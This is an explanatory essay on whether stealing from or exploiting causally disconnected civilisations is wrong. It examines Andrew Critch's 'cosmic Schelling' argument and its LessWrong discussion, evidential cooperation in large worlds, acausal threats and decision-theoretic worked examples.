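# Is it wrong to steal from or exploit civilisations we can never have contact with?

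## What stealing could mean where there is no contact

If other civilisations exist, most are probably too far away for any signal to pass between them and Earth. A small literature in ethics, political philosophy and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) concerns what people owe to such civilisations. One question is whether the norm "stealing is bad" holds between parties that can never affect each other. Some who think it does argue that the norm is useful at every scale of organisation. Others argue that similar agents probably make similar choices, or that a society of distant civilisations may already share norms. An older tradition in political philosophy ties justice to mutual advantage, which seems to leave such parties outside the scope of justice. On another view, whether an act harms or wrongs somebody does not depend on contact.

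The question came up in 2026 on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, an essay by Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety. The essay starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of Schelling points, which are the options people choose when they must match each other's choice without communicating. For example, two people who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but not where, will probably both try the Eiffel Tower. Critch applies the idea to morality. He imagines asking a very broad population of civilisations "is stealing good or bad?", with each trying to give the most common answer. He calls the answer most of them would give the cosmic Schelling answer, and argues that for stealing it is "bad". This verdict is only pro tanto, meaning that theft counts against an act but stronger reasons may still favour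 it.

A reader commenting on the post asked about stealing from civilisations "we're not causally connected with", and doubted that Critch had given any argument for "bad" over "good" in that case. The reader suggested that successful civilisations learn norms by coordinating with parties they can affect, and that one might hope those norms generalise to parties they can't affect. The reader thought this would be more likely if further scales of coordination are still to come, for instance if dealing with alien civilisations turns out to be important. They also thought it would be more likely if power is widely spread than if one company has taken over the world and coordination outside it no longer matters.

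Both conditions concern practice. A civilisation that has had to apply the norm between people, then between states, then between planets has some reason to hold it as a general rule, but one with a single centre of power may never have needed the norm.

In a short reply, a commenter, evidently Critch, agreed with the hope about generalising. He expects people to settle eventually on "irreducible-computation-causation" as the notion of causation that matters for morality, after which the disconnected case would no longer be special. He did not define the phrase, but it probably means that if two reasoners in different places carry out the same computation, and no shortcut would give its result, that computation counts as a cause of what both of them do. In a follow-up comment, someone asked whether anything selects for that notion among civilisations that survive and grow. This is a fair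 worry, since Critch's case for the norm relies heavily on survival and growth. A civilisation that robs its neighbours risks war and loses trade, but it is hard to see what it loses by mistreating someone it can never have contact with.

### Who is out of contact

Two civilisations are causally disconnected when neither can send the other any signal, object or influence. The simplest reason is distance. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, a forum introduction to the subject, points out that a traveller who left Earth now at the speed of light would never reach most places in the universe. The expansion of space is accelerating, so beyond a certain distance, which cosmologists call a horizon, the gap widens faster than light can close it.

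Whether a civilisation lies beyond the horizon depends on when it exists as well as where. Telescopes pick up light that left some galaxies billions of years ago, and those galaxies have since passed out of reach. Anyone living there when the light left could in principle have influenced Earth, but anyone living there now can neither influence Earth nor be influenced by it.

Other branches and other universes, if there are any, are disconnected too. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into branches that share a past but, for practical purposes, never interact again. Some cosmological theories posit universes with no shared history. People in a recently split branch would have the same languages, laws and habits as people in this one, so each group could infer a lot about the other. People in separate universes could rely only on very general reasoning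 about what civilisations are like. This difference matters for what theorists call acausal dealings, in which neither party influences the other and each relies on what it can infer about the other.

Two civilisations are still connected if only one can affect the other. People alive today can affect people in the year 3000 and get nothing back from them. A generation that drains an aquifer steals from its successors in the ordinary sense, because it leaves them without the water. Simulators can alter or stop the world they simulate, and the people in it can affect the simulators too, unless nobody ever looks at the simulation's output. In the comments, Critch speculates that Earth may well sit inside something that outsiders built and are watching, and that they would judge how threatening its inhabitants are by how they treat sentient life. If so, conduct on Earth affects what the watchers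 do.

Some civilisations have not been met yet but could be. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden discusses how misaligned AI systems might behave towards aliens. (ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the proposal to benefit distant agents' values because one's own choice is evidence about what similar agents choose.) He distinguishes aliens that such a system encounters within the part of the universe it can affect from aliens it never encounters and can only infer exist. The aliens it may yet encounter are not disconnected from it. They could become trading partners or enemies, so ordinary prudence already gives some reason to treat them well.

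### Critch's definition

Critch wants a definition of stealing that would make sense to almost any civilisation, so he leaves out money, law and private property. He defines stealing as breaching, without permission, the resource boundaries of another agent or subsystem that is capable of mutual coordination, "in a way that predictably destabilizes anticipations of control and possession". Even a wholly communal society has expectations about who will use what, and stealing disrupts them.

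Critch explains in the comments that his use of "boundaries" came from working on a mathematical account of embedded agents, which are agents that form part of the world they act on. He described such an agent by an information-theoretic boundary between it and its surroundings, and noticed that wherever agents persist, there are tendencies to respect their boundaries. He then looked for English words for pushing or pulling things through a boundary, and "stealing" was the word for taking things out.

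Critch's definition of stealing excludes predation and parasitism where they are stable, because everyone involved already anticipates who will control what. He grants that some people would want to include them, but he leaves them out to find a norm that a very wide population could accept. Suppose a conqueror seizes a tenth of a province's harvest, and his heirs do the same every autumn for three hundred years. The first seizure is stealing, because it wrecks the farmers' plans. By the last, every farmer plants with the loss in mind, so the seizure no longer counts as stealing, although the farmers are no better off and never agreed to it. Settled exploitation, in the sense of taking unfair advantage of another's weakness, therefore needs a separate argument.

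Critch sketches an argument against exploitation in reply to a commenter, who proposed as a cosmic Schelling answer that it is good to exploit sentient beings who have no effective power. Critch thinks this is probably false unless "no effective power" also means that nobody powerful is willing to defend them. He suggests that sentient beings in general would want a norm of mercy, as a kind of cosmic insurance in case they become powerless themselves, and would expect most others to say the same. He labels this speculation and is less confident of it than of the norm against stealing. His argument against exploitation relies on the fear of becoming powerless, whereas the one against stealing relies on what a civilisation needs in order to function. A civilisation that is confident it will never be weak therefore has less reason to want a norm of mercy.

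The phrase "resource boundaries" in the definition also causes trouble when there is no contact. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, objected that he regularly shuts down AI agents and reclaims their resources when he writes software with them. Another commenter answered that this isn't stealing on Critch's definition, because those agents currently have no resource boundaries or resource rights, though the commenter could imagine slightly different worlds where the question would be harder. On this reading, a boundary exists partly because somebody recognises it. Nobody on Earth has recognised any boundary belonging to a civilisation past the horizon, and it is unclear what recognising one would involve.

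The other phrase, "capable of mutual coordination", can be read in two ways. If it means capable of coordinating with somebody, distant civilisations easily qualify, since each must have coordinated internally to become a civilisation. If it means capable of coordinating with the thief, they don't qualify unless mutual inference counts as coordination. The commenter who discussed Wei Dai's agents leaned towards the narrower view, saying that norms like these make obvious sense when the parties' power differs by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and perhaps when they can communicate or change strategy in response to each other. Critch doesn't specify which reading he means. The broader one suits his purposes better, because a definition that excluded civilisations we can't contact would make the reader's question empty.

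### Five candidates

Nobody can carry an object across a cosmic horizon, so if the norm forbids anything between disconnected civilisations, it must forbid something else. The five candidates below start with the one closest to ordinary theft.

**Taking what a civilisation not yet met would claim.** Suppose one civilisation sends out probes and converts every star it can reach to its own use, while another, a billion years behind, would later have reached half of those stars. The latecomers lose something, and they may one day confront whoever took it. But they controlled nothing at the time, so the act breaches a boundary only if expecting future control is enough to create one. Critch's definition mentions anticipations of control, which gives the latecomers some basis for a claim if they had already made plans for those stars, and very little if they had not yet evolved. Because the two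 civilisations could still meet, this is a hard case about first claims, and the same difficulty would arise over an unexplored continent.

**Simulating a civilisation.** A simulator could start from physical laws, run many possible histories forward, and stop at one that contains a civilisation worth studying. In a big enough universe, something very like that civilisation may exist. If the simulator copies its discoveries, the original civilisation still has them, and none of its plans fail as a result. The copying breaches a boundary only if exclusive use of an idea is a resource, and even people who defend patents on Earth do not usually think that an independent discoverer has robbed anybody. A full simulation may not be necessary. One commenter quoted an earlier essay by Critch, which argues that formal proofs about another party take much less computation than simulating it. A civilisation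 does not steal from distant mathematicians by proving a theorem they have also proved.

Using the simulated minds is different because the victims are the simulated people, and the simulator is in contact with them. A simulation, in Critch's sense, matches something outside itself, while a digital vivarium is a computed world built as a home for new life, with no original. Copying a real civilisation's discoveries requires a simulation, but someone could exploit minds in a vivarium. So the wrong, if there is one, doesn't depend on any distant civilisation, and seizing what the inhabitants have come to control could meet the definition of stealing without acausal reasoning.

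**Biasing the predictions of distant reasoners.** Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described how a civilisation might bias predictions made with the universal prior. This idealised method of prediction considers every computer program that outputs the data seen so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs describe entire universes with simple physics, and civilisations may arise in a few of them. Such a civilisation could work out that reasoners elsewhere rely on the universal prior. It could then write, at an easily specified spot in its own universe, a string that matches a reasoner's data up to the present and then departs from it in whatever way serves the civilisation. The program "run this universe and read the string at this spot" would fit the data, so the reasoner would have to give it weight.

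Suppose, for illustration, that the honest explanation of the data takes 100 bits, and that the manipulators' universe, together with directions to the string, takes 105. The manipulators' program then has 1/32 of the honest program's weight, too little to matter much. But if 64 programs of that length all favour the same prediction, together they outweigh the honest one by two to one. No signal passes between the universes, so the manipulators have influence only because the reasoner treats their universe as a possible explanation of the data.

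The reasoner can also remove the manipulators' leverage. In the comments on universal distributions, Critch asked which one was meant, since there are many. Some are full of agents whose choices would make the distribution a bad model of reality, and he holds that a distribution that doesn't survive reflection on this isn't a coherent model. If he is right, a careful reasoner would not keep using a prior that it knew others were manipulating. Such manipulation pushes something in through the victim's boundary, whereas stealing takes something out, so "fraud" is the better word, at least until the victim acts on a bad prediction and spends its resources on the manipulators' ends.

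**Threats that each side only infers.** Civilisation A works out that B, far beyond the horizon, would hate for certain things to exist. A resolves to make those things unless B devotes part of its territory to something A values. B, reasoning about civilisations like A, infers the threat and gives in. Neither ever observes what the other does, but part of B's territory now serves A without B's free consent. If such threats generally worked, no civilisation could count on using its resources for its own purposes. Of the five, this comes closest to robbery between civilisations with no contact at all. Critch condemns the version with contact, in which one civilisation demands under threat of force that another abandon its values. He also considers avoiding coercive boundary violations to be cosmically Schelling-good.

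The threat can work only if B models A closely enough to know what A wants and whether A would go through with it, and A models B closely enough to expect compliance. Nobody has a reason to threaten a civilisation that reliably ignores such threats, since carrying one out would use up some of A's resources and gain it nothing. So this kind of theft needs a victim that reasons well enough to notice the threat but not well enough, or not firmly enough, to refuse it.

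**Enjoying others' restraint while showing none.** A civilisation may care about what happens in places it will never see. Suppose that B cares about wild ecosystems wherever they are, that A cares about some kind of art wherever it is, and that each could accommodate the other's concern by giving up a little. If B does this and A doesn't, A benefits from B's restraint without giving anything up. A hasn't taken any of B's resources or breached any boundary. At most, B's hopes about civilisations like A are mistaken, and B will never find out. On Critch's definition this is free-riding, and it might be exploitation if B's good nature counts as a weakness. This candidate also applies most widely, since it requires no simulations or threats, only a choice that every civilisation faces whether or not it thinks about the others.

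### The structure of the choice

Game theorists call this choice the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard story, the police offer each of two suspects a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both inform than if both keep quiet. In an invented version with civilisations, a theft gives the thief a gain of g = 1 and the victim a loss of h = 4. "Theft" here means any act that benefits one side by making the other worse off. When the parties are disconnected, the victim never notices the loss, and the 4 measures its size by the victim's own values. The table lists A's result first.

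| | B refrains | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| A steals | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

A gets exactly 1 more by stealing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both steal for that reason, each ends up with −3, when each could have had 0 if neither stole.

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. If B steals with probability q, A expects 1 − 4q from stealing and −4q from refraining, so stealing is better by 1 whatever q is. Between neighbours the calculation often changes, because A's theft can alter what B does later, and the expected loss from reprisal can easily exceed 1. When B is beyond the horizon, A's act can't affect q, so a causal reasoner who cares only about its own total will always steal.

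Evidential decision theory instead recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. If A and B reason in similar ways, A's stealing is evidence that B steals too. Suppose B steals with probability 0.8 given that A steals, and 0.3 given that A refrains. Stealing then has an expected value of 1 − 3.2 = −2.2 for A, and refraining has −1.2, so A should refrain. If their reasoning is less similar and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, stealing has an expected value of −1.4 and refraining has −2.0, so A should steal. A should refrain when the difference between the two probabilities is greater than g/h, which is a quarter here. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that this is a way of arranging to receive good news, since A's restraint has no effect on what B does.

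Critch's remark about irreducible computation seems to mean that the reasoning A and B share counts as a cause of what both of them do. A causal reasoner who accepts this can no longer hold q fixed while weighing the two acts, and may refrain for much the same reason as the evidential reasoner. But this argument applies only where the reasoning really is shared, so it gives A no reason to leave alone a civilisation that settles such matters quite differently.

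## The argument that stealing is bad at every scale

Much of Critch's case for the answer "bad" in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* concerns how people who can't talk to each other can agree. He starts by comparing several versions of the meeting in Paris. In one, a visitor has lost her phone. She doesn't know whether her friend has sent her a time and place, or whether he thinks she has received them. In another, every network in Paris is down, and both of them know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Her best guess is probably the Eiffel Tower at noon in both versions, but she can be much more confident of it in the blackout, because she knows her friend is also trying to guess where and when to meet.

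Critch then adds ten strangers, picked at random from everyone alive, who are all trying to join the same meeting. He expects most readers to become more confident that they will guess the most common answer, even though there are more people to coordinate.

Part of this is ordinary statistics. Suppose 60 per cent of people would go to the Eiffel Tower and 40 per cent to Notre-Dame. A single stranger has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the tower. The chance that a majority chooses it is about 75 per cent in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent in a group of 101.

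The rest comes from the effort of the walk. People who hate a wasted journey will stay at home unless they are fairly sure of company. In a larger group, each person is surer which place is most popular, so more of them set out, and knowing this makes the others more confident of company. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect. It works only if enough people are confident at the start. In another invented case, 20 people out of 100 will go to the tower whatever happens, 30 will go if they expect at least 20 others there, and 50 will go if they expect at least 50. If everyone knows this, all 100 go, but if only 15 were going whatever happened, nobody would join them.

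The best guess also depends on who is guessing. A longtime Parisian wrote in the comments that their first thought was the square in front of Notre-Dame, the official zero point for France's roads. They asked an AI model, Gemini, which suggested the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and Notre-Dame when asked in French. Critch wants a population so broad that such local knowledge wouldn't help, and its members would have only very general reasoning to rely on.

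### The Schelling version of a question

Critch generalises the Paris example by defining a "Schelling version" of any multiple-choice question. For a question Q and a population P, the Schelling version, S(P,Q), asks which answer to Q would be most common in P if each member answered separately, with little or no communication, and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. The definition is circular, since the right answer to S(P,Q) is whatever most members say in reply to it, but Q gives them a starting point. Someone asked "Is Asia big?" may wonder what Asia is being compared to, but will say yes without hesitation if the aim is to match everyone else's answer.

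The cosmic version is C(Q) = S(G,Q), where G is a population that includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. Critch treats the members of G as real, though nobody knows who they are or how many there are. He claims only that there is a fact about what they would say if they were trying to agree about theft, not that they are trying to. There would be no such fact if the population split exactly in half, which he thinks very unlikely.

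His only assumption about what "good" and "bad" mean is that calling a behaviour good tends to encourage it, compared with calling it bad. He therefore doesn't need to assume that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks.

### From stable plans to a cosmic answer

Applied to "is stealing good or bad?", the argument has five steps.

1. **Norms against stealing are easy to sustain.** Anything that maintains plans and resources needs some of them to stay where they are. Even in a bacterium, the chemical pathways mustn't interfere with each other too much, and computer processes that ignore each other's claims on memory can crash. Stealing, as Critch defines it, upsets expectations about who will use what. So most civilisations, weighted by population, probably develop some norm against it.
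2. **Norms in favour of stealing are hard to sustain.** If every part of a civilisation had to guard its supplies against every other part, long-term plans would suffer and a lot of effort would go into defence. Critch sees two ways round this: a civilisation could have no internal divisions at all, or it could mean something else by "stealing". He regards both as evasions.
3. **The difference is easy to notice.** The argument against stealing is short and general, while the arguments for it need contrived conditions.
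4. **Noticing it makes answers converge.** Respondents who are trying to match each other expect the others to have noticed it too, so "bad" gains support in the way the Eiffel Tower does.
5. **"Bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.**

An obvious objection is that Critch builds the conclusion into his definition of stealing, since almost anyone would oppose taking things without permission in a way that wrecks people's plans. He largely accepts this. He says the basic argument has to be nearly trivial because other minds couldn't otherwise be relied on to find it, and he is interested in how the guessing game amplifies a small advantage. He also admits that he can't rule out a longer argument that would overturn the result.

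Weighting by population matters because scale-invariant norms help civilisations grow large, and large civilisations have more members to answer the question. Critch calls a norm scale-invariant if it can be applied, with benefit, between individuals, between groups, and between groups of groups. He suggests that a civilisation can even hold the norm against stealing in a form that extends itself to larger scales, by believing that there should be norms against stealing at every scale.

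Suppose again, with the same invented numbers, that a theft gains the thief 1 and the victim loses 4, so together they lose 3. Imagine two federations of ten civilisations each. In the first, every member robs another member once a century and is robbed once itself, while in the second nobody steals. Each member of the first federation ends the century 3 worse off than it would have been without theft, and the federation ends it 30 worse off. The second federation should eventually outgrow the first. Critch therefore gives little weight to the objection that theft often benefits the thief, because a theft that leaves the thief and victim worse off in total is a loss at the next scale up.

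People can extend the norm against stealing for much more mundane reasons. In *How does The Circle grow, exactly?*, an essay about how people widen the group they cooperate with, an imaginary character, Bob, decides that people shouldn't steal from outsiders either, because trade is worth much more than stolen cattle. This is a good reason, but it only applies to outsiders he can trade with.

### Recognising, endorsing and adhering

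Critch distinguishes between recognising, endorsing and adhering to a norm. A civilisation recognises "stealing is bad" as the cosmic Schelling norm if it can tell that most respondents would give this answer when trying to agree. It endorses the norm if it tells its own members or outsiders that the norm is good, and adheres to it if it makes some real effort not to steal. A civilisation that lives by raiding its neighbours could recognise the norm without endorsing or adhering to it, or could hypocritically endorse it while continuing to raid.

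The three can differ widely. Suppose about 1 per cent of the cosmic population follows a norm in favour of some behaviour and benefits slightly, about 99 per cent has no norm about it, and almost nobody has the opposite norm. Critch thinks "good" could still be the cosmic Schelling answer, if it is easy to work out that this norm is more useful than its opposite. He says that in some communities where he grew up, anyone trying to match other people's answers on a survey would have confidently answered that premarital sex is bad, yet most people were having it.

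So even if Critch is right about stealing, it doesn't follow that most civilisations refrain from it, or that anyone ought to. He says plainly that the gap between what is and what ought to be remains.

The answer may also be hard to find. Critch imagines a question that 10 per cent of the population answers "good" for a simple reason, 20 per cent answers "bad" for a simple reason, and 70 per cent answers "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. If polled, 80 per cent would say "good". But a civilisation that knows only the simple reasons will see "bad" ahead by two to one and mistake it for the focal point.

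The winning answer in the guessing game depends on what the 70 per cent believe about each other. If they realise how numerous they are, they will say "good", and "good" will win. If each thinks it has found an argument that hardly anyone else can follow, they may say "bad" instead, making it the most common answer. Critch leans towards "good" if more successful civilisations are also better at understanding and choosing norms. In that case, people on Earth would get the answer wrong because they don't know the difficult argument.

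Theft from civilisations beyond contact could easily be a question of this kind. It is simple to argue that the theft can't harm the thief, because nobody can retaliate, and just as simple to argue that it is still stealing. The arguments from correlated decisions are much harder, and a young civilisation has little idea how many others have worked through them or what they concluded.

### Civilisations that form no larger system

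Critch's argument already includes disconnected civilisations among the respondents. To find out whether the norm also protects them as possible victims, one can repeat the steps, replacing "is stealing good or bad?" with "is it good or bad to steal from a civilisation one can never have contact with?"

The first step fails for civilisations that can never meet, because it relies on a larger system whose members prosper or fail together. Cells belong to a body and citizens to a state, and Critch expects civilisations that meet to become parts of a super-civilisation, which theft between them would weaken. Two civilisations on opposite sides of a cosmic horizon don't belong to any such system. They can't trade or go to war, and the collapse of one doesn't affect the other.

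Theft also affects growth differently in the two cases. A victim that loses 4 to a neighbour has less grain to plant or fuel to burn, so it grows more slowly and has less to trade. When the thief is across a horizon, the victim usually loses only by its own values, and its growth is unaffected. (Threats are an exception, because a victim that gives in hands over part of its territory.) In most cases, then, only the thief's gain of 1 could affect anyone's growth, so selection, if it has any effect here, slightly favours thieves.

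The second step fails as well. A civilisation could openly approve of stealing from civilisations it can never contact and still enforce strict property law at home. Its supplies would be just as secure, and its plans would work just as well.

"Bad" may nevertheless be the cosmic Schelling answer to the new question. The game allows only two answers, so a slight difference in how conspicuous they are can decide it. Respondents who already know that "stealing is bad" is the answer to the general question would find it easier to apply that than to agree on an exception, and would expect others to do the same. "Bad" is therefore probably the right guess, but only because it is conspicuous, and not because of any link to survival or growth. The Eiffel Tower is the right answer in the Paris game for a similar reason, but that doesn't give people a reason to go there when they aren't meeting anyone.

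Critch offers practical reasons for taking cosmic Schelling norms seriously. Following them makes an agent recognisable as a good partner, avoids the harms of hostility, and makes Earth look like a civilisation worth dealing with instead of a threat to be contained. These reasons apply only if somebody can find out how Earth behaves and respond. A later critic in the comments on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* argued that the main reason to care about the cosmic answer is that distant civilisations can affect each other through some channels. The critic added that coercion through such channels is probably fairly easy, for instance by simulating things the other civilisation would hate. If so, the channels that give distant civilisations a reason to follow the norm also let them break it by coercing each other.

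### Whether shared computation is a kind of causation

If Critch's reply about the disconnected case is right, and "irreducible-computation-causation" is the kind of causation that matters for morality, then civilisations that reason alike are connected after all, and his argument about larger systems might apply to them.

A small program that Critch describes elsewhere in the comments helps show what he may have in mind. It starts at 0, keeps adding 3 while the total is below 1,000, and then prints the total. Most people can see that it prints 1,002 without going through all 334 additions. A computer that does every addition and a person who works out the answer in her head reach the same result without communicating, and the same fact of arithmetic explains both results. Critch suspects that the most widespread Schelling norms are ones that can be reached by reasoning, without lengthy simulation.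 If so, a short argument against stealing could explain why civilisations in a great many places refrain from it.

Critch had already argued in *Acausal normalcy*, a 2023 essay, that two parties with no contact could reach agreement by writing proofs about each other. Critch points to results in logic that avoid an endless regress of A reasoning about B reasoning about A. The simplest is Payor's Lemma. In a rough application to stealing, let E be the statement "both civilisations refrain", and suppose each adopts the rule "refrain if it is provable that, if E is provable, E is true".

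Suppose E is provable. Then "if E is provable, E is true" is provable too, because anyone who can prove E can also prove that E follows from any assumption. Both rules therefore apply, both civilisations refrain, and E is true. This proves that if E is provable, E is true, so both rules apply even without assuming that E is provable, and both civilisations refrain.

A and B exchange nothing, and the same short piece of logic determines what both do, so in that sense the computation does seem to cause both outcomes. But the proof works only if each civilisation knows that the other has adopted the rule, and neither can check this across a horizon. They might think it likely that civilisations of a certain sort adopt rules like this one, but that isn't enough for the proof.

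Critch's reply also needs an explanation of when two reasoners are running the same computation. One civilisation may refrain from theft because it fears reprisals, and another because an ancient law forbids it. They behave the same way for different reasons, so if the first stopped fearing reprisals, the second would still refrain. Even if nearly every civilisation agrees that stealing is bad, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are running the same computation.

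Causation normally matters in ethics because it is how an act harms someone. A shared computation only explains why two civilisations act alike, just as a shared design explains why two clocks strike noon together though neither makes the other ring. To derive an obligation from shared computation, Critch would also need a principle, perhaps that agents are responsible for everything their reasoning brings about, wherever it is carried out. Such a principle may be defensible, but he doesn't defend it in his reply.

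Nobody answered the follow-up question about whether anything selects for this notion of causation, but there is a partial answer. A firm that runs one trading program on a thousand machines will do better if it treats each of the program's choices as a choice for all thousand, since they will all buy or sell together. Competition could therefore reward thinking in terms of shared computation among machines whose trades all affect the same firm, but it wouldn't reward anyone for extending the idea past a cosmic horizon.

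### Splitting the question

One commenter thought that Critch had combined two questions: whether stealing from the in-group is bad, and whether stealing from the out-group is bad. The commenter argued that a civilisation that robs only outsiders would find "is stealing bad?" an unnatural question. Asked the two questions separately, it would say that stealing from the in-group is bad and stealing from the out-group is good, and would expect similar civilisations to say the same.

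Critch agreed that splitting questions up is important but disagreed about the answer. He said that theft between groups is theft at the next scale up, and that the larger system can flourish through trade or be destroyed by conflict, just as each group can. He conceded that if respondents had to say whether it is better to steal from the in-group or the out-group, the answer might be the out-group, because people deal with outsiders less often. He wasn't confident even of that, because such thefts might start wars.

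The commenter found this plausible, with reservations. Law enforcement gets harder at larger scales, so conflict between nations is harder to escape than conflict between people. The commenter also wondered how many civilisations deliberately look for arrangements that benefit everyone, and how many just try things haphazardly until something works well enough.

If the question can fairly be split once, it can be split again, into outsiders a civilisation can meet and outsiders it can't. Critch's reply covers only the first group, because for the second there is no larger scale to appeal to. His concession that less frequent dealings make theft less serious is also awkward here, because it implies that theft from a civilisation with which no dealings are possible is the least serious kind.

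### Following one's own morality

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked why he should act on cosmic Schelling answers at all. He suggested asking the cosmic population whether to act on one's own sense of right and wrong or on the cosmic Schelling answer. He thought most would choose their own sense, because the argument for it is simpler. He said he doesn't currently need to coordinate with civilisations elsewhere in the cosmos. He would rather act on his morality all things considered, which only sometimes means going along with a Schelling point.

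Critch called this reasonable. He wants cosmic Schelling answers to be one consideration among others, and thinks a judgement that deliberately ignored them would not be "all things considered". He also holds that the cosmic population would itself approve of civilisations having their own ideas of the good. When pressed for practical benefits this century, he said that paying some attention to scale-invariant norms reduces the risk of destructive conflict between humans and AI, of AI-powered wars between human groups, and, if Earth is in a simulation, of that simulation being shut down.

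These benefits all involve parties who can act on Earth, so they don't answer Habryka where contact is impossible. People whose own morality already condemns exploiting distant strangers don't need the cosmic answer. For people whose morality permits it, the answer is poor evidence of wrongdoing, because it is only what others would say in a guessing game where players try to match each other rather than find out what is wrong.

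### Averaging over everyone's idea of "all minds"

The cosmic answer depends on who is in the population and how much weight each member gets, and people will disagree about both. Critch proposes a way to reduce the disagreement. His procedure starts with any distribution D over possible minds that seems suitably general. Each mind in D has its own idea of what a suitably general distribution would be. Averaging these gives a new distribution D′, repeating the process gives D″, and so on. He speculates, claiming only more than 50 per cent confidence, that "stealing is bad" would be the Schelling norm at each stage, unless someone had deliberately chosen D to produce a different result.

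A commenter worried that repeated averaging would lead to a strange result, because some agents may think that the cosmic population consists only of themselves. Others give these agents some weight and get none back, so each round moves weight towards the agents who count only themselves. The commenter explained this using description length, the measure behind the universal prior. If X can describe Y briefly, and Y can describe Z briefly, then X can describe Z fairly briefly by going through Y. But X may be able to describe both Y and Z briefly even if they can't describe each other briefly, so concern can flow in only one direction.

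An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that outward-looking minds make up 99 per cent of D and self-regarding minds the other 1 per cent. The outward-looking minds assign 90 per cent of the weight to minds like themselves and 10 per cent to the self-regarding minds, who assign all of it to themselves. Each round then reduces the outward-looking share to nine-tenths of what it was. The outward-looking minds lose their majority in the seventh round, and their share is about 35 per cent after ten rounds and about half a per cent after fifty. Their share keeps falling towards zero only because the self-regarding minds give them no weight at all. If the self-regarding minds gave them 1 per cent, the outward-looking share would settle at one-eleventh, about 9 per cent.

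Critch replied by asking whether this sort of solipsism helps civilisations at increasing scales. He thinks civilisations do better when their members at least behave as if they know that other members exist and do useful things. We might therefore expect few solipsists at the start, but in the example 1 per cent was enough. A stronger reply would be to stop the process after a few rounds, since his argument doesn't require it to run for ever.

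Critch's reply also concerns only the members of one civilisation, who depend on each other. A civilisation could value all its citizens and trading partners, give no weight to anyone beyond the horizon, and still keep all the benefits he describes.

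## The argument from correlated decisions

A civilisation that gives no weight to the interests of anyone beyond its horizon may still care what happens there. It may want less suffering or more art everywhere, and distant civilisations can advance or set back those goals. It can't influence those civilisations, but if they reason as it does, its own choice is evidence about theirs. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to act on that evidence.

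The idea goes back to a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. In a simplified version, 20 people receive the same letter, and each must reply C or D without consulting the others. A reply of C pays each of the other 19 players $2, and a reply of D pays the sender $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance. Sending D earns her $5 more than sending C whatever the others do, but each player gets only $5 if everyone sends D, compared with $38 if everyone sends C.

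The letter adds that Hofstadter picked the players because they think alike about odd problems. A player who settles on C should therefore expect more Cs from the others than if she had settled on D. Hofstadter named this kind of cooperation superrationality. He compared it to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it and all get the same result if they do so correctly. The reasoning is most persuasive when the other 19 players are exact copies of the first, in identical rooms, because they can then hardly answer differently.

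In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) applied this to the universe at large. He thinks superrationality seldom matters on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. His argument for distant civilisations assumes that the universe, or a collection of universes, is big enough to contain many agents who think about such choices much as people here do. These agents must differ in what they value, since otherwise they would have little to trade, and they must care about what happens in places they can't reach. The argument also assumes that a rational agent must take account of what its choice reveals about others, as evidential decision theory requires and causal decision theory doesn't.

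In one of Oesterheld's examples, someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where hardly any is left. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 to her, or help to build a happy, inventive society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values. Far away, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things, but also of wars and suffering animals. She could reduce that suffering while giving up little of what she values. If each helps the other's cause, both do better than if each pursues her own. Oesterheld draws the same conclusion about exploitation, because agents who give up chances to exploit other value systems have reason to expect that similar agents will do so too.

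"Theft" again means any gain made by setting back what another civilisation values. For example, A might save some effort by mining the last wild planets in its region, even though B cares about wild planets everywhere.

### When refraining pays

Let Δ be how much likelier B is to steal given that A steals than given that A refrains. Stealing gains A g but goes with an extra expected loss of Δ·h, so, as in the earlier example, refraining is better when

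Δ·h > g.

With the invented values g = 1 and h = 4, A should refrain from stealing only if Δ is greater than 0.25. The overall likelihood of theft doesn't matter. If A thinks B has a 90 per cent chance of stealing if A steals and a 60 per cent chance if A doesn't, Δ is 0.30 and A should refrain. If the chances are 20 and 5 per cent, Δ is 0.15 and A should steal, even though B is much less likely to steal than in the first case.

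The argument can apply even when the potential victim can't return the favour. Suppose A can harm only B's values, B can harm only C's, and C can harm only A's. None of them can repay the one that spares it, but the same condition applies if A's choice is evidence about C's. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, a forum post announcing his paper, Oesterheld points out that nobody needs to check afterwards whether the others complied. It's enough to know beforehand that they reason similarly.

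A large population is supposed to make up for weak correlation. Oesterheld imagines a billion agents, each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do, so if we cooperate, we should expect 10 million more cooperators. In Hofstadter's game, a larger population helps a great deal because each C pays every other player. With 19 others, C is the better choice when Δ, the increase in each one's probability of choosing C if we do, exceeds about 13 per cent. With a billion others, Δ only has to exceed 2.5 in a billion.

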